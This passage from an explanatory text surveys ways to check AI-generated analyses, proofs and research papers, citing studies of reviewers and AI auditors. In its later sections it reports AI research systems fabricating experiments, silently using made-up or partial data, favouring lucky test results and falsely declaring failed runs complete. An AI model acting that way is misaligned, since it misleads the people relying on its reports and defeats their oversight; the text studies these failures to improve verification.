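| Omission | 200 invented patients for whom the call has no effect | No difference | 4 percentage points fewer readmissions with the call |

The test for the unit fault works only with a real record. If the analyst made up a small file with costs in dollars, the script would process it correctly, because the fault is a mismatch between the script and the units in the hospital's file. The other tests can use invented data.

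To test for the omission fault, the analyst could give the 200 invented patients the same mix of illness, calls and readmissions as in the original example. The script would then report the same gap between 13% and 17% as an effect of the call, although the analyst had built the data so that the call had no effect. But an analyst who thinks of this test has already thought of the variable that the script leaves out.

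## Cheap checks that give strong guarantees

For some problems, a check that takes seconds can settle whether an answer is right, whereas passing ten tests is weak evidence of correctness for most scripts. The simplest example is substituting a solution back into its equation. If an AI reports that x = 3 solves x³ + x = 30, calculating 27 + 3 = 30 confirms it, regardless of how the AI got the answer.

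Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

Substitution doesn't show whether any solutions are missing. If an AI gives only x = 2 as the solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, substituting 2 confirms that answer but doesn't reveal that x = 3 is also a solution.

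Substituting a solution back into the equations can also mislead when the numbers involve rounding. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. The wrong solution x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001, which is easy to mistake for rounding error. This happens because the two equations are nearly the same, so very different solutions almost satisfy both.

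### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Some calculations allow a random check that catches any error with a known probability. The standard example is the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. To get each entry of the product AB, you multiply a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and add up the results. Suppose an AI multiplies

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[2, 0], [1, 3]]

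and reports the product C = [[4, 6], [10, 13]]. The last entry should be 3 × 0 + 4 × 3 = 12.

Recomputing the product of two matrices, A and B, to check a claimed answer C is easy, but it takes a billion multiplications by the usual method if each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that needs far less computation. The checker multiplies B by a random vector r of 0s and 1s, then multiplies A by the result. If C is correct, this must equal C multiplied by r.

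For r = (1, 1), B times r is (2, 4), and A times (2, 4) is (10, 22). But C times r is (10, 23), so C is wrong. The table shows all four possible vectors.

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Yes |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because its 0 cancels the column that contains the error. Half of the vectors expose the error here, and at least half will do so for any wrong product. If an entry in column j is wrong, changing the jth number in r from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes the mismatch in that entry's row by the size of the error. The mismatch can't be zero both times, so at least one vector in each such pair exposes the error.

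Each random vector therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of missing an error, and ten independent ones have at most a 1/1,024 chance of all missing it. For the large matrices, ten rounds take about 30 million multiplications, or 3% of the work of redoing the product. Recalculating ten randomly chosen entries would take even less work, but if only one of the million entries were wrong, this check would find the error about once in 100,000 attempts.

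With whole numbers, the test never flags a correct product. If a fifth of all products were wrong, at most about one in 4,000 of those that passed ten rounds would be wrong. In the earlier example, where the check caught 60% of errors and had some false alarms, one in ten of the results that passed was wrong.

The guarantee requires the checker to choose the vectors at random after the AI has given its answer. An AI that knew them in advance could adjust a wrong product until it passed. Computers also round most decimal numbers, so the checker has to allow small mismatches, and small errors can then pass. The test doesn't check whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

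A similar check works for algebra. Suppose an AI expands (x + 2)(x − 3)(x + 4) as x³ + 3x² + 10x − 24, when the third term should be −10x. Setting x = 0 gives −24 for both expressions and misses the error, but x = 1 gives −30 for the original and −10 for the expansion. Two different polynomials with no power above x³ can agree for at most three values of x, so a whole number picked at random from 1 to 1,000 has at most a 0.3% chance of missing an error.

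### Metamorphic tests

You can seldom check a data analysis by substituting its result into an equation, but you may know how the outputs for two different inputs should be related. For example, shuffling the rows of a file of costs must not change the mean cost, and doubling every cost must double the mean. Software engineers call this kind of check a metamorphic test. It requires running the program twice, but you don't need to know the correct answer independently.

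A check can catch a fault only if it tests a relation that the fault breaks. The table shows four faulty ways to calculate a mean, each applied to the numbers 0, 3, 4 and 13, whose mean is 5.

| Fault | Result | Shuffle the numbers | Double each number | Add 10 to each number | Append a copy of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by one less than the number of values | 6.67 | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
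| Leaves out the first value | 6.67 | Catches, if a different value comes first | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Leaves out zeros | 6.67 | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Returns the median | 3.5 | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

Together, the four tests catch three of the faults, although doubling catches none. This result depends on the choice of faults, so it isn't a general catch rate. The median passes every test because it shares all four properties with the mean. Raising the largest number from 13 to 17 would tell them apart, since the mean would rise by 1 and the median would stay the same. Wrong programs can also share the properties that generic consistency checks test, which is why the checks that Hamdi and colleagues' agents relied on let so many through.

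In the readmission example, adding rows to the contacts table should not change the mean cost of an admission. If the analyst repeats one expensive patient's row, the script with the join fault will count that patient's admissions more often and the mean will rise slightly. But repeating the whole contacts table would not reveal the fault, because every admission would count twice as often as before and the mean would stay at $12,444.

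Catching the omission fault depends even more on the choice of test. If the analyst randomly reassigns the phone calls among all patients, the apparent effect disappears, as it should, and the script passes. It passes because the shuffle also removes the link between calls and illness. If the analyst instead shuffles the calls separately among the seriously ill and the less ill patients, the script still reports about 4 percentage points fewer readmissions with the call, even though the calls are now random within each group.

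### Conservation and convergence

In a physical simulation, some quantities must balance. If water flows between two sealed tanks that hold 100 litres in total, the total must be 100 litres at every step. Checking this total immediately catches a program that takes 5 litres from one tank and adds 4.5 to the other, but it misses a program that moves 5 litres when it should move 0.5, because no water is lost.

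Data analyses have a similar balance. The 10,000 admissions in the readmission example cost $120 million in total, and joining another table should not change that. The join fault raises the total to $134.4 million, which is much easier to interpret than a 4% change in the mean when nobody knows what the mean should be. Comparing totals misses the unit fault, which multiplies the costs by 100 both before and after the join.

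Simulations also allow a more demanding check, the convergence test. Most simulations divide time or space into small steps, and theory often predicts how quickly the error should shrink as the steps get smaller. The test compares the actual rate with the predicted one.

The area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/3. A program can estimate it with the trapezoid rule, which adds up the heights at evenly spaced points, counting the two end heights at half their value, and multiplies the sum by the spacing. Halving the spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. The faulty version below counts the end heights in full.

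| Intervals | Correct program | Error | Faulty program | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3750 | 0.0417 | 0.6250 | 0.2917 |
| 4 | 0.3438 | 0.0104 | 0.4688 | 0.1354 |
| 8 | 0.3359 | 0.0026 | 0.3984 | 0.0651 |

The faulty program also approaches 1/3, so with enough intervals its answer would look fine. But its error only halves each time, which reveals the fault. The test works even if nobody knows the exact answer, because it can compare the changes between successive estimates. The correct program's estimate changes by 0.0313 and then by 0.0078, a ratio of 4, while the faulty program's two changes have a ratio of only 2.2.

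A program that correctly solves the wrong problem can still pass. If the task called for the area under x² but the program used x³, its result would converge at the right rate, but to the wrong answer. To catch this, engineers sometimes choose a solution in advance, work out which inputs would produce it in the intended equations, and check whether the program recovers it. A program that lacks a term will normally reach a different solution. Song and colleagues' checker for MOOSE files compares the equations directly with an expert's version, so both methods depend on someone knowing the right equations.

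### Machine-checked proof

When there are only a few possible inputs, trying them all is as good as a proof. If the number of days before a patient returns ranges from 0 to 365, an analyst can run the readmission rule on all 366 values in less than a second. Most programs have far too many possible inputs for this.

A machine-checked proof can cover them all. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker, a fairly small program, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the AI will have to try again.

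Until recently, most software was too much work to prove correct. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). The report describes how Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

Many such libraries already have fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned these tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover inputs under 64 MB and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. A 64 MB file contains about 500 million bits, so testing could never cover every possible file.

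The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody has to, because a proof checker checks the proofs. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

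Formal verification now takes less effort in mathematics too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. Mathematicians had needed months to verify the original 129-page proof.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its output is correct. The readmission script could have such a proof and still contain all five faults. A stronger specification can also cover the output. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format. This was possible because the standard defines what the program should do, and most data analyses have no comparable standard.

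Writing a good specification is harder than it looks. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

An AI can make the same mistake in a specification as in the program, just as it can in tests it writes itself. It might specify that a readmission is a return in fewer than 30 days and then prove that the script follows this rule for every patient. The proof would be valid, but the script would still have the boundary fault.

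Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, choosing the right specification and model becomes the bottleneck. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but say such a run can't show whether the code is correct. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, but the sorting example shows that the problem is real.

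A proof also assumes that its model of the computer is accurate. The proofs for the 123 libraries use a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They cover the compiled program that the processor runs, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes similar work on x86 processors, which are more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model.

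In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that working with compiled programs reduces what people must take on trust, but thinks they must still trust too much, including the models of the processor and operating system. Keles notes that even well-known verified systems had bugs, and wants people to say which properties have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

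### Is checking easier than doing?

Some answers are very easy to check, but AI safety researchers disagree about whether checking work is generally easier than doing it. This affects whether people could safely hand research over to AI systems and check the results.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is usually easier than doing it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but hard to find. Leike argued that everyday life is similar. People can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and employers can judge employees' work in much less time than it takes to do.

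Leike's most relevant example for technical work is peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet in an experiment, reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence that reviews are reliable than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree on a paper because they all missed the same error.

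Leike acknowledges exceptions. For example, finding a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden in code may take longer than rewriting the code, especially if the checker can't safely run it.

John Wentworth disagreed in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which criticises similar views held by the researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth thinks most products in an ordinary house have faults that buyers don't notice but that would have been worth paying to avoid. Someone may have a sore neck for years without realising that the position of their screen is causing it. Companies have little reason to fix such faults, because buyers don't know to look for them.

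Wentworth gives software as another example. Someone who pays a contractor for code has to check that it does what they want and has no security holes. They could ask for a formal proof, but stating exactly what they want might take as much work as writing the code. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, but the difficulty here is in writing the specification.

Several people replied that Wentworth had shown only that checking is hard, not that it is harder than doing the work. A buyer may overlook a refrigerator's faults, but would have much more trouble building a better one. Another reply distinguished work a reviewer doesn't understand from work the reviewer wrongly believes is correct. Only the second kind is dangerous, because the reviewer can send back the first or ask for an explanation.

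Wentworth answered that delegation is unsafe if even one essential property is hard to check. This argument is convincing when one missed fault would be disastrous, but for ordinary work, a check can be worthwhile even if it misses some faults.

Leike is still optimistic, but in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) he reports little progress, after much of a year's research, on supervising hard tasks that have no clear measure of success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that human judgement is systematically flawed on some of these tasks, so AI-generated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

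### Both arguments in the readmission example

For four of the five faults, checking the script's work is clearly easier than writing the script. The analyst can compare one cost with a printed bill, add up the costs before and after the join, read how many rows the model used, and run the readmission rule on all 366 values. These checks might take ten minutes, while writing the script by hand could take hours. The analyst could also ask the AI to print the totals and row counts at each step to make the checks even quicker.

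But these checks are easy to list because the faults in the example are already known. An analyst with a new script has to guess which properties matter, and a single missed fault can make a result wrong.

The omission fault fits Wentworth's argument best. Once someone points out that the script ignores how ill the patients were, confirming it takes a minute. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike likewise says that judging a reported bug is much easier than finding it. But to be sure that the script leaves out nothing else, the analyst would have to work out what influences both who gets a call and who returns to hospital, which is a large part of designing the analysis. Some of those influences, such as whether a patient lives alone, may not be in the hospital's data.

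## Judging the report without the code or data

Every check so far has needed the code, its output or the data, but many people who rely on technical work see none of these. A manager gets two paragraphs from an analyst, a journal reviewer gets a manuscript, and someone who asks an agent for an analysis may read only its closing message. These readers can judge whether the method makes sense and whether the conclusions follow from the results. GRIM and statcheck can test some of the printed numbers, but readers have to trust the author for most of the rest.

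### What a summary leaves out

Readers of a summary usually don't learn about discarded runs. Suppose an AI looks for an effect of the follow-up call separately in ten age groups and reports only the group with the clearest result. If the call does nothing, each comparison still has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A reader who saw all ten results would therefore consider a single significant one weak evidence.

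In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe a system that takes a published machine-learning paper, looks for an improvement to its method, and writes a new paper about it. They had to generate about ten ideas for each successful one. The system also kept changing its code until the results beat the original method's, so the researchers acknowledge that some of the improvements may be due to chance.

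A summary may also hide how the AI handled the data. In one of the system's tasks, a program had to tell familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The usual test code supplies the two kinds in separate batches, and the AI often adjusted the scores using statistics from each batch. Those statistics therefore contained information about the answer, and the results improved for the wrong reason. Miyai and colleagues write that an expert would recognise the mistake immediately. But the expert would have to see the code, because normalising the scores sounds like good practice when described in a summary.

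The system's papers sometimes described extra experiments that it had never run, although its instructions forbade this. These were usually in the supporting analyses, where a reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results. When an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see how much each contributes, the system often made them up, and its review score rose. Giving the system a well-organised record of the real results reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The system used Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may do this less often.

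Even a statement that the work is finished can be wrong. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) cite a test on 97 scientific workflows in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. They also cite an evaluation of reports by Kosmos, an AI research system. Experts judged 85.5% of its statements about data analysis accurate, but only 57.9% of those that combined findings into a broader interpretation. A short summary is likely to contain a lot of interpretation.

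### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Journal reviewers are probably the most studied readers of technical reports. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Some reviewers didn't know the paper was part of a study, so this trial is closer to everyday practice than most experiments with planted errors.

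Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise a similar trial that William Baxt and colleagues ran in the same year. On average, the 203 reviewers caught about a third of the paper's ten major errors, and 68% of the reviewers missed that the conclusions did not follow from the results. That error is especially informative because a reader can find it without the data or the code, by comparing one part of the paper with another.

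The largest of the three trials also tested whether training helps. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. They sent each reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors (29%) in the first paper, before any training, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third.

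Training reviewers made little difference. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained ones 2.7, with low confidence in the difference. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months after training. Even the trained reviewers missed almost two-thirds of the major errors.

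Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason reviewers miss errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, with or without training. Someone who reads an AI's summary in five minutes will probably do worse, although a summary is shorter.

The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors related to the study's context.

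All these errors were in the text, so a reader could in principle find them. A wrong line of code may leave no sign in the text, and then even a perfect reader would miss it.

### Checking patient records

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Signs of false data included duplicated rows in a spreadsheet, impossible values and incorrect calculations. For some trials he had only the manuscript, while for others he also had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and he compared what he could find in each case.

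| What Carlisle could see | Trials | Found false data | Judged fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Manuscript and patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |

If false data were equally common in trials with and without records, reading the manuscript alone would have revealed only about 4% of the cases that the records revealed. But the journal sometimes asked for records because a trial already looked suspicious, so the trials with records may have had more problems to begin with. If the true rate in trials without records was only a quarter as high, at 11%, reading the manuscript alone would still have revealed only about 15% of the cases.

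Carlisle also decided for himself which data were false, and he knew which trials came with records. Some of his verdicts may be wrong, but a duplicated block of patients is hard to explain innocently, and a reader could not find one in a table of averages.

### Rerunning the authors' code

Readers who distrust a report can ask for the code and data and rerun the analysis, but this is often difficult. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2018 study whose authors requested the data and code for 204 randomly chosen papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. Many of the papers' authors did not supply what was needed, so the other 74% were not necessarily wrong.

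Reviewers can find errors at a much higher rate when the code and data are available. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Abel Brodeur and colleagues re-examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. They could fully reproduce the results of more than 85% of them, but found coding errors in about 25%, not counting minor problems such as missing packages.

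These two figures show that a successful rerun proves little about whether the code is correct. Even if every paper that failed to reproduce had a coding error, those papers would account for at most 15 of the 25 percentage points. So at least about one paper in ten had a coding error and still reproduced its published results, though some of these errors may have had little effect on the conclusions.

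A faulty script gives the same wrong answer each time it runs because it applies the same instructions to the same data. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have left out the same five countries every time someone opened it. The readmission script with the join fault will count the same 800 admissions twice and print $12,444 on every run.

Rerunning the code still helps check whether it produced the reported results. It can reveal a miscopied number, a result from an older version of the script, or an experiment that was never run. It can also expose results that vary between computers, as with the Willoughby-Hoye scripts. But it doesn't test whether the code does what the report describes, or whether the method suits the question.

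Changing the analysis tests a result further. Brodeur and colleagues also ran 5,511 re-analyses with different but reasonable choices, such as another set of control variables or a different sample, and about 70% supported the original result.

A reviewer can also write new code from the description alone, which may reveal an error in the original code. One researcher tried this with 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 63.5%, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. However, someone who follows a description of a flawed method will reproduce the flaw, and a failed attempt may only mean that the description left out a detail.

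### AI-written papers with and without their logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. They invented a task that the systems' AI models could not have seen in training, in which a program had to tell whether sequences of coloured shapes followed a hidden rule.

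In one experiment, researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that something was wrong. The researchers suspected that the systems might train on the test data, but found no case of this.

Luo and colleagues found that in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and reported scores above the limit, including three of 100%. It did not always disclose what it had done. Agent Laboratory used part of the data in one run and made up a dataset in another, and disclosed neither in its papers. The researchers could recognise the impossible scores because they had changed the labels themselves, but an ordinary reader would not have known the limit.

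Some choices had no good reason behind them. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. A reader who saw only the four chosen datasets could not tell whether they had been selected carefully.

The systems also favoured runs with good test scores, which inflates the reported results. If ten methods are all 70% accurate and each is tried on its own 1,000 new cases, the best will score about 72% on average, by luck alone. To measure this preference, Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate projects, ranked by their results on the training and validation data. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked project when the test scores followed the same ranking, but chose it 49% of the time when the researchers reversed the test scores. For Agent Laboratory,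 the share rose from 1% to 10%.

Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find such problems by reading the finished paper. For each of four problems, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The auditor received either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs, which record each step of the work. Its instructions described what to look for.

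| Problem | Paper alone: catch rate | Paper alone: false alarm rate | With logs and code: catch rate | With logs and code: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Only the best test results reported | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

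The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. If 20% of all projects had one of these problems, a project that passed the paper-only audit would still have a 19% chance of having one, compared with 7% for a project that passed the audit with logs and code.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Some problems were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand. To make a project appear to have trained on test data, they changed its code and logs, but they don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, nobody could have done better than guess from it, so the test's design partly determined the result. Readers do face the same situation, though, when an AI makes such a mistake and doesn't mention it.

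The auditor and both research systems are also old now. A better auditor would probably make more use of the logs, but it could not recover information missing from the paper. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require submissions of AI-generated papers to include the logs and code.

### Explanations for people who don't program

People who can't read code often rely on the AI's explanation of what it did. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether a good explanation is enough for them to assess the work. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional programming or data science experience. An AI had analysed 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. For each of eight tasks, the participants read a plain-language account of the AI's methods and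 results, then listed any shortcomings.

The conditions favoured careful checking. Each task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. The three best participants would earn a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment, and everyone first had to describe the AI's method in their own words. Virk and Liu also corrected the explanations where necessary so that they matched the code, an assurance that ordinary users don't have.

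Together, the participants found many real flaws, including technical ones, but many of these were each noticed by only one person. The group found no flaw consistently, and some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision went unnoticed.

Spotting several of the missed flaws required little or no technical knowledge. When the AI had to explain sudden peaks in sales, it ignored holidays, and most participants overlooked this even though they worked in marketing or sales. In another task, the AI had to find the conditions that would maximise sales, but it considered only values within the range the company had already tried. Nobody asked what would happen if the company spent more on advertising than it ever had.

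Participants were better at noticing a wrong step than a missing one. For example, nobody named a variable that the AI should have added to help predict sales. People in the spreadsheet studies also had trouble finding omissions.

Some results were also hard to judge in the form the AI gave them. It reported that its sales model had a mean squared error of about 133,936,095, which means little to most readers. Its square root, about 11,600, is a typical error in the same units as the sales figures. A manager could compare that with a normal week's sales to judge whether the model was useful. Several participants wanted graphs or concrete examples instead of statistical measures.

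In a second study, 18 new participants read explanations that separated the AI's steps, sometimes with two alternatives for each step. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this when they saw the separate steps alone, compared with five of ten in the first study. When the explanation also listed alternatives, four of nine noticed. The alternatives may have distracted people, but the groups are so small that these differences could be due to chance.

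The samples are also too small to give a reliable catch rate for business users in general. The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, which is much weaker than current models and probably made more mistakes of this kind. But the participants struggled to think critically about an unfamiliar method, and a better model does not change that. They might have done better with their own company's data, since they would have known more about what to expect.

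### Reading the readmission report

Suppose the readmission script has every fault except the unit fault, and the AI sends the analyst's supervisor this report:

> We analysed 10,000 hospital admissions. The mean cost was $12,444. Patients who received a follow-up call were about 4 percentage points less likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

The supervisor has little reason to doubt the report. The number of admissions is correct for the original file, but the script calculated the mean from 10,800 rows and left some patients out when estimating the effect. "Within 30 days" is the definition the analyst asked for, but the script doesn't follow it. In each case the report describes the intended analysis, so the work would look correct to a supervisor who compared the report with the original request. The unit fault would be easier to notice in such a report.

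Of the other four faults, a careful reader has the best chance of finding the omission fault. The report doesn't mention any adjustment for how ill the patients were, and a supervisor may ask whether the two groups were similar before the calls. The reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' trial were relatively good at spotting biased randomisation, a comparable problem. But they had a description of how the researchers formed the groups, whereas this report doesn't mention that nurses reached fewer of the seriously ill patients.

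Asking the AI to run the analysis again would produce the same numbers. The supervisor would learn more by asking for the number of rows after each step, the exact rule for counting a readmission, and a list of every analysis the AI tried. The script itself should print the row counts, because an AI that writes them from memory may again give the number of rows it intended to use. The printed counts would reveal the join fault even to a supervisor who can't read code.

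## Asking a second AI to check

A supervisor who can't judge a report or script can give it to a second AI and ask what is wrong with it. Only two of the 506 accounts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey mentioned doing this in the summer of 2025. It is now one of the cheapest checks available. When Litvak had general-purpose AI models review ten psychology papers between March and June 2026, each review cost $0.004 to $0.40. Refine.ink, a specialised commercial service, charged about $50 per paper.

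The low price of asking a second AI is attractive because people take a long time to check AI output themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

The second AI's ability to find errors depends on the material it receives. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor, for example, did much better with the code and logs than with the paper alone.

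### Planted errors in research papers

Litvak's reviewers saw only the text. Of the 100 planted errors, the worst system caught 30 and the best, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Together, the eleven systems caught 93, though some were the same model with different settings. The systems missed partly different errors, but if their misses had been fully independent, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

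The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's details of preregistration (a plan that researchers make public before a study) and the statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had tried other measures and left them out.

Using more systems also means reading more comments. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, and an unknown number were false alarms.

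Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subjects, including genomics, econometrics and mathematics. An AI wrote the errors, and the researchers judged 33 of the 40 they examined to be genuine. In the main test, on 24 papers, the best system caught 71.6% of the errors. It used GPT-5.5 to read each paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% when given the whole paper and a single prompt. Six models that used the passage-by-passage method caught 83.3% between them.

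The close match between the two best scores, 71% and 71.6%, is probably a coincidence, because both depend on how hard the planted errors were to catch. The results by type of error are more informative. Nguyen and colleagues' best system caught 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a reversed sign. People tend to do best on simple slips, so a person and an AI may each catch errors the other misses. However, some of the small changes may not have been real errors.

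This study did not measure false alarms directly either, but it collected users' votes on 690 comments from a public version of the tool. Users disliked 283 of them, and an AI classified 109 of those as false alarms. In another test, GPT-5.5 made an average of 16 comments on strong conference papers and 22 on weak ones. Even good work gets a long list of comments, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

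### What scientists thought of AI reviews

Experts can measure false alarms by judging each criticism a reviewer makes. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The models could read the supplementary files and, for about three-quarters of the papers, the code. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

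| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

About one in six of the AI models' criticisms was wrong or unclear, roughly twice the rate of the best human reviewers. But 26% of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had, and 82% of these were correct. A second AI can therefore add many correct criticisms even after experts have reviewed the work.

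Nobody knows how many faults the papers contained, so these percentages aren't catch rates. As a rough substitute, Kim and colleagues measured how many of one reviewer's criticisms another reviewer also made. One AI model made 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as the 26% made by another human.

The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN normally keep within their collaboration. The models also reported things as missing when they were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

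In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), scientists were impressed that the AI reviewers read the code. One admitted to not doing this regularly because "it would consume a substantial amount of time". The paper also reports that the AI reviewers found problems human reviewers had not raised, including reported results that did not match the code's output and bugs that silently corrupted calculations.

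### An audit of results, data and code

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both the errors a checker caught and its false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote the programs. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from a different company, checked them by reading, without running anything.

For the test of reported results, Dong took 74 correct programs, each with a log, a results file and a short report, and made a faulty version of each. In 49 faulty versions, the files disagreed with each other. In the other 25, Dong fabricated a result by writing the same wrong number everywhere, either 1,000 times too large or 5% off. A simple program that traced each number to its source found all 49 disagreements but none of the fabrications.

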